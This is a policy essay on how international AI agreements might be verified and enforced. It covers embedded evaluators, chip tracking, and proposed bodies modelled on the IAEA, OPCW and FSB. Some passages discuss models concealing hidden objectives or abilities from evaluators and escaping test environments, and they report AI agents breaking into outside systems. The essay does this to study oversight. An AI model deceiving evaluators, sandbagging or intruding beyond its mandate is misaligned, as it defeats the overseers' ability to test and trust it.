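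The closest developers have come to offering continuous checking is a proposal to have an outsider work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The analyst Poe Zhao, in The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, describes an independent evaluator who has an employee's access and can follow training as it happens. Checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous abilities.

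Such an evaluator could check several parts of the example promise at once by reading the training records, comparing the model under test with the one going on sale, and asking an engineer why a job had restarted. They would learn much that competitors would like to know, but the company could bind them to secrecy as it does its staff. They would struggle to find a data centre that the company had not mentioned.

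METR's inside access to OpenAI and Anthropic was temporary and began only after the incidents it was investigating. An embedded evaluator would have been at OpenAI in early July, when the company was deciding whether to restart its tests.

Whoever pays the evaluator may influence the findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small and depend on fees from the companies they assess. The paper compares this with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Evaluators may also own shares in a developer or hope to work there.

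Industries have pooled the cost of inspection before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV testing organisations. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint standards body that would test models before release. Evaluators paid from a shared fund would not depend financially on the one company they were checking, although they would still depend on the industry.

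Governments could pay instead, but the US government currently spends very little. Its main AI testing centre has $15 million a year, while the British institute has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. American developers released 59 notable models last year, so the US centre's budget comes to roughly $250,000 per model.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and auditors under the White House Accord report to the board of the company they audit. If evaluators find a dangerous fault but may tell only the company, they can do little except try to persuade it to act. Requiring evaluators to tell a regulator in serious cases would solve most of this problem without making trade secrets public.

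Chinese rules do not yet give outside evaluators a continuing role inside AI developers. According to Zhao, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. Official guidance also warns that models may deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Under an agreement that relied on embedded evaluators, China would have to create this role, and possibly fill it with people Washington trusts.

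### Safety claims that tests cannot settle

Critics argue that even full access to a model's answers would not prove the most important claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, focus on claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during a test can give the same answers as a model without one.

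Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes 90% of the time by concealing it. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is still about 9%. More tests of the same kind help only if the model's concealment sometimes fails.

Evaluators share some of these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become even less accurate when evaluators test groups of agents instead of a single model.

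Seth and Sankarapu consider testing sufficient for showing that a model has a particular ability, or for measuring bias. To find hidden objectives, they want evaluators to examine the model's internal workings as well. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. A detector that works on deception staged by researchers may miss other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

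The detectors also need the model's weights and internal signals, which outside evaluators rarely receive. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could run the detectors on the developer's own machines. The lack of access also means that two governments could both keep the example promise, with a verifier confirming that outsiders tested every large model, and still miss a dangerous one.

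### Keeping secrets while being checked

A developer's model weights may be worth billions, and a state may run military work alongside other work in the same data centre. An inspector with enough access to catch a breach may also have enough to copy the model. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make checks credible without exposing state or company secrets.

Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off, even from the machine's owner, while the chip processes it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable now, on a limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive. For extremely sensitive work, it calls for serious investment in data-centre security and expects a scalable system to take a few years of intense effort.

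The main difficulty is that rivals would distrust each other's equipment. China has reason to doubt a sealed American device in its data centres, as the United States would a Chinese one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing devices that do only one narrow job, and building a data centre that both sides have checked. Computers there would run agreed tests on sensitive material, and only the results would leave. Both sides would still have to agree on which results to release, since even short answers can reveal sensitive information if a verifier may ask enough questions.

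Baker and colleagues warn that highly effective verification could also do harm by concentrating information and power, so they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months. That would spare universities and small companies, but any project below that threshold would go unchecked.

### Hidden and scattered chips

The size of that gap is uncertain. Researchers often cite 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, as a scale at which outsiders could detect a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that this figure rests on a single analysis, which did not establish how small a detectable site could be. It also notes that researchers have hardly studied detection when the owner actively conceals the site.

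Ten thousand chips could complete the forbidden run in about four months if each performed 10^15 operations a second without a break. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, they would take nine or ten months. If the limit were 10^25 operations instead, they would need about a month at the lower speed.

A state could make hiding harder by registering chips at the factory and checking their location, as the United States is considering for exports. A secret site of this size also needs engineers, a large electricity supply and thousands of chips missing from someone's records, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have several chances to find it. Detailed rules for smaller, mobile devices, especially weapons, are much harder to agree on, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, because no army wants a rival to inspect its drones.

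These limits seem acceptable for the example promise, which concerns only the largest runs. They would become serious if better methods allowed a small, scattered collection of chips to train a dangerous model. The agreement would then need to cover smaller runs, which would require checks on many more people.

### After a breach

Even perfect detection achieves little if no response follows. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but does not specify what response would deter a violation. The same problem exists within countries. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds that under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, the evaluator could not block a release and a developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. A developer might then have little reason to answer the evaluator's last questions.

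Even without a penalty, information can change behaviour. In the earlier example of two firms, audits could give each firm enough confidence in the other to keep its own promise, and reliable verification could do the same for states. But if each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does, both will want breaches to be penalised.

One option is to build the penalty into the hardware, so that a chip stops when it reaches a limit or loses its licence. This would be fast, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in one evening would probably object. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which protects against abuse but lets each of them delay it.

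Few governments could run a system like this today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led in part by Chinese and British researchers, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between Washington and Beijing to take a long time.

The two governments could begin with methods that already exist, such as visits at short notice, protected records, interviews and a safe channel for whistleblowers, and add devices as engineers show that they work. They would also have to agree in advance how to treat a refused visit. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Without a similar rule, a state that had broken its promise could keep inspectors out for two weeks, finish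 the training run, and then let them in.

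## Proposals for an international institution

An agreement on inspections also needs an organisation that can send the inspectors, judge what they find and call governments together. No such organisation exists for AI. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the United Nations in New York that raised the idea of creating one. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests:

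- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

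Twenty-two leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, signed the Call at its launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Russia did not sign either, so the Call had no support from any permanent member of the UN Security Council, the only UN body that can impose sanctions on every state.

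The Call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime. It also asks companies for "mandatory" testing, although a company cannot make a test mandatory for its rivals. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has its own inspectors, but an institution that only had to "enable" verification might not.

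The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have and to threaten executives with prison. He is probably right about the delay. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in July 1957, but its full inspections of countries without nuclear weapons started only in the 1970s. But governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate a new agreement, and enforcement would do little for countries that have no power over a leading developer.

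### From New York to Paris

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution. The same day, a UN scientific panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council. These steps publicized the idea but did not start negotiations on a new body.

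The next large meeting took place outside the UN on 9 November, when President Macron brought together about fifty participants, in person and by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, also took part. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the resulting statement, cites the September Call as groundwork. France and Britain therefore seem to have stayed off the first list for reasons other than opposition to its aims.

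The Paris commitments are more practical. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository for non-sensitive results. Developers agreed to give qualified outsiders access and to build ways to shut their systems down. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

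The signatories promised only to study a mechanism for cooperation. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that Britain plans to make AI a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. If they do, the common framework will have to specify when one country accepts another's tests.

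### Canada's technology stability board

In September Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The FSB's members are 24 countries, the EU, and organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the committees that write banking standards. The countries send officials from their finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators.

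The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system, and its members agree by consensus on how to deal with them. Each country then has to write the agreed standards into its own rules. Members also review one another's progress and publish the results. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, so a government that falls behind faces criticism from its peers and perhaps from investors. That pressure does not always keep governments on schedule. Bank regulators agreed in 2017 to start applying the last part of the Basel III capital rules in January 2022. In 2020 they postponed the start to January 2023 because of the pandemic, and both the EU and the United States missed the new date.

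Some of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) work would suit AI. A similar board could track how many hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the same few models, which no national regulator can see alone. It could also collect incident reports. Australia would then have learned of the other break-ins by OpenAI's agents from the board instead of from OpenAI. The FSB also publishes an annual list of about thirty banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and these banks must hold extra capital. A similar list of AI developers would be short and fairly easy to draw up.

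The FSB's standards are much easier to check than any yet written for AI. A bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €45 billion of its own funds to meet a minimum capital ratio of 4.5%, and an extra 1% for its systemic importance adds €10 billion. AI has no agreed ratio for the safety of a model. FSB members also supervise their own banks with legal powers, whereas only four of the 31 specialised AI bodies that Schwab and colleagues found have enforcement powers. Peer reviewers would have little to examine in a country with no AI supervisor.

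Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also said that the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The FSB has no comparable role, since it does not examine individual banks. A board that tested models would need expert staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems, so it would be more like an international version of the UK AI Security Institute. It would also need either the developers' consent or national laws that require them to cooperate.

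Membership is another difficulty. China belongs to the FSB but not to the G7, and Solomon was discussing the new board with G7 ministers. Starting with allies would be quicker, though the board would then have no member that could influence DeepSeek.

On 3 December, days after an AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon called the board urgent, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). When reporters asked whether it would definitely be created, he did not answer directly, saying, "We're working with our allies." The same day, he announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research on cybersecurity, a small fraction of the British institute's budget.

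### Certifying states instead of companies

A board without legal powers depends on its members' goodwill. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using access to markets instead. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for how a country oversees civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises the developers on its territory.
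3. The organisation audits the state's system of supervision and does not certify individual companies.
4. States that pass receive a certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states.
6. They can also refuse to export the inputs for AI, such as specialised chips, to uncertified states.

The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of the certificate, so that each new member closes another market to the states outside.

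The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well a state supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from opening new routes to America if their home country supervises them poorly. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

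Under this scheme, the Portuguese inspector in the WardNote case would not have to get records from Canada. A Canadian authority would inspect the developer under Canadian law, and the international organisation would check that the authority did its job. The organisation could stay fairly small, and company secrets would mostly remain with the home government.

However, the penalty would also harm many companies that had done nothing wrong. If Canada lost its certificate because it supervised one developer badly, Portugal would have to refuse products built on any Canadian model, including safe ones. It would have to refuse WardNote even if India had kept its own certificate. Governments might therefore hesitate to withdraw a certificate.

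### The scheme under trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally ban imports from one another or treat similar products differently because of where they come from. They can make exceptions to protect human life, public morals or national security, among other things.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against the way it was applied, because the United States had demanded essentially the same programme that it used at home and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and negotiated more widely, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system. An AI certificate would therefore have a better chance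 of surviving a similar challenge if states could earn it by different methods, and if members had seriously tried to reach agreement with the states left out.

Members would still have to show that each ban helps to prevent the harm. That seems possible for a product that contains an uncertified model, but much harder for an office chair whose designer consulted an uncertified chatbot. Customs officers could not tell that chair from any other, and the manufacturer might not know that the designer had used the chatbot. Katie Moussouris raised the same objection to the American order against products "developed using" DeepSeek. The scheme would be easier to defend and to run if it covered only models and products that contain them. Many of those reach customers as online services, which fall under a separate trade agreement and do not pass through customs.

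States cannot be certain that the security exception will cover their measures. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that a state cannot simply declare that the exception applies, because the measure must relate to a situation such as war or an emergency in international relations. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when it ran short of members because the United States had blocked appointments. A state that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Retaliation is therefore probably a bigger danger to the scheme than a lawsuit.

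### If a large state refuses

Suppose a large state exports $1,000 billion of goods a year, and the ban would cover 40% of them. Staying uncertified is worth $80 billion a year to the state because its AI industry avoids restrictions.

| Share of its exports that members buy | Exports under the ban | Share it can sell elsewhere | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $100 billion | Two thirds | $33 billion |
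| Three quarters | $300 billion | One third | $200 billion |

The state refuses to join when the group is small and joins when it is large. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why joining is hardest for the first members, who pay more for imports and risk retaliation while the ban is still too weak to change other states' decisions.

Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so a group that excluded both would have to give up the AI that its hospitals and companies use. It would also lose much of its control over chips without the United States. If the United States joined, a Chinese developer would face limits on both its inputs and its customers. The Financial Action Task Force has had its greatest effect on smaller economies, and it has never put the United States or China on its lists.

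Trager and colleagues also limit their scheme to civilian AI. A state could keep its certificate while its military trained a dangerous model, unless the military used developers and data centres that the civilian authority inspects.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

IAEA inspectors can work like accountants because nuclear material is physical. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 120 kg. It should have 480 kg left. If inspectors measure 478 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error explains the difference. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. For plutonium that a state could use quickly, it aims to detect a diversion of that size within about a month.

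The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies a list of dangerous chemicals. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals in the most dangerous group, and only for purposes such as medicine, research and protection. Inspectors compare a plant's stocks and equipment with what it has declared, and can take samples. Their work is harder than the IAEA's because many chemicals have ordinary uses, but a nerve agent in a sample is still strong evidence.

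Accounting would not reveal the theft of a model, because the thief copies the weights and the owner still has them. A limit on computation would also become outdated as methods improve, unlike the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each change would bring more companies under inspection and require another negotiation.

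Measuring a model's ability directly is even less reliable. Two teams testing the same model may get different results because one gave it better tools or more time, whereas two laboratories weighing the same plutonium should get nearly the same answer. The model may also hide what it can do. Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because inspectors can count them and estimate how much computing they did, but this does not show whether the result is dangerous.

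### Consent, and what follows a violation

Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which allows inspectors to visit other sites, usually with 24 hours' notice. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty open only the facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would instead need its strongest inspection powers in the United States and China, because they have the most important sites to inspect and the most to hide from each other.

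The chemical weapons treaty is stricter on paper. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse, though it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request they consider abusive. No member has ever made one, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return. A right to short-notice inspections in an AI treaty may therefore achieve less than the text suggests, unless the agency's own staff can start them.

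Both agencies depend on governments to punish a violation. The IAEA's board can cut off technical assistance and report a state to the Security Council. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after the agency's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

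These delays would be far too long for a training run that lasts twelve days, but the agencies have had successes. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last of the declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. Governments wanted that result and needed a body they trusted to confirm it. An AI agency would probably also do best at confirming limits that the large states had already decided to accept.

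### Bodies that already exist

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has forty experts who summarise research without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others can discuss AI governance. Its first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, and another is scheduled for New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can demand information from a company.

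The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has the first binding treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under Joe Biden, signed it in September 2024, but signatories are bound only if they also ratify it. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It would affect a government's use of WardNote more than the training of the underlying model.

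The most technical of these bodies is a network of government AI institutes. It includes institutes from Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, but not China. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods. The Paris signatories plan to base their common framework on this work, which could give the network's methods more influence. The institutes would still need developers to give them access.

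| Body | Set standards | Verify | Convene states | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the Call for Control (proposed) | Yes | "Enable" verification, by means not yet decided | Yes, at capability thresholds | Not mentioned |
| Technology stability board (proposed) | Recommendations, if it follows the FSB | Tests of models, as Solomon describes it | Yes | None, if it follows the FSB |
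| International AI Organization (proposed) | Yes | Audits of states | Yes | Loss of certificate, then trade bans by members |
| FSB | Recommendations | Peer review | Yes | Publicity |
| IAEA | Yes | Its own inspectors | Yes | Loss of assistance; referral to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Under its treaty | Its own inspectors | Yes | Loss of rights; referral to the UN |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | Yes | No |
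| Council of Europe convention | Broad legal duties | Reports by the parties | Yes | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Shared test methods | Joint tests, with developers' consent | Government experts | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | The two governments | No |

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The agreement in the last row dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

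The channel would help most when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. If an American company's test agent entered a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, an American official could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare incident, so the official might have nothing reliable to say. Each government would also need a channel to its own developers.

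A hotline also needs officials who will answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end. A stolen model, a break-in and a market crash might each involve different officials.

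Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the summit counted as the exchange due that month.

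The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major" military operations. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile might violate the first version but not the second. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

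Rivalry over chips continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

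### Washington's objection

Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control, and in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

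Serious arguments support this position. American companies lead the field, so an international limit would restrict them first. If China cheated while the United States complied, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Inspectors from a global body might also pass on secrets, and states with no AI industry could vote for rules that would not burden them. Bessent adds that strong American models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones.

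Trump does not reject every agreement, though. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". These remarks suggest that he objects more to a body where many states vote than to a deal with the one competitor he takes seriously. Such a deal would cover most of the leading developers, but the states outside it would have no say in its terms.

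### Beijing's position

China has been much more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China supports a leading role for the UN, help for developing countries and an equal right to develop AI, and it criticises export controls as an attempt to hold others back. In Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

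This position also suits China's interests, because a country under export controls gains from a rule that allows everyone to have the technology. China did not sign the Call for Control, and its proposals have focused more on cooperation and access than on inspection. It has not described what foreign inspectors could see in a Chinese data centre, which makes it harder to judge how much control it would accept. The United States has not described what inspectors could see in its own data centres either.

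### Representation for poorer states

Governments of poorer countries worry that others will write the rules for them. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that seven countries took part in all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. Two African leaders and no Latin American leaders signed the Call for Control at its launch. To address this concern, the Call for Control asks for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

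The choice of institutional model greatly affects which countries are included. South Africa is the only African member of the Financial Stability Board, although regional groups let about seventy other countries take part in discussions. A technology stability board that began with the G7 would have an even narrower membership. Under the certification scheme, a country with no dangerous AI could still lose access to markets because it had no trained supervisors. Members could avoid this by paying for training or by exempting countries with no large data centres.

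Giving every state an equal vote would represent them better, but it would make the United States less likely to join. The IAEA's 35-seat board is a compromise. The outgoing board fills 13 seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 under regional quotas. An AI agency could divide its seats the same way. The United States and China would then almost certainly sit on the board that judged their own compliance. Poorer states could outvote them but would have no way to make them open a data centre to inspectors.
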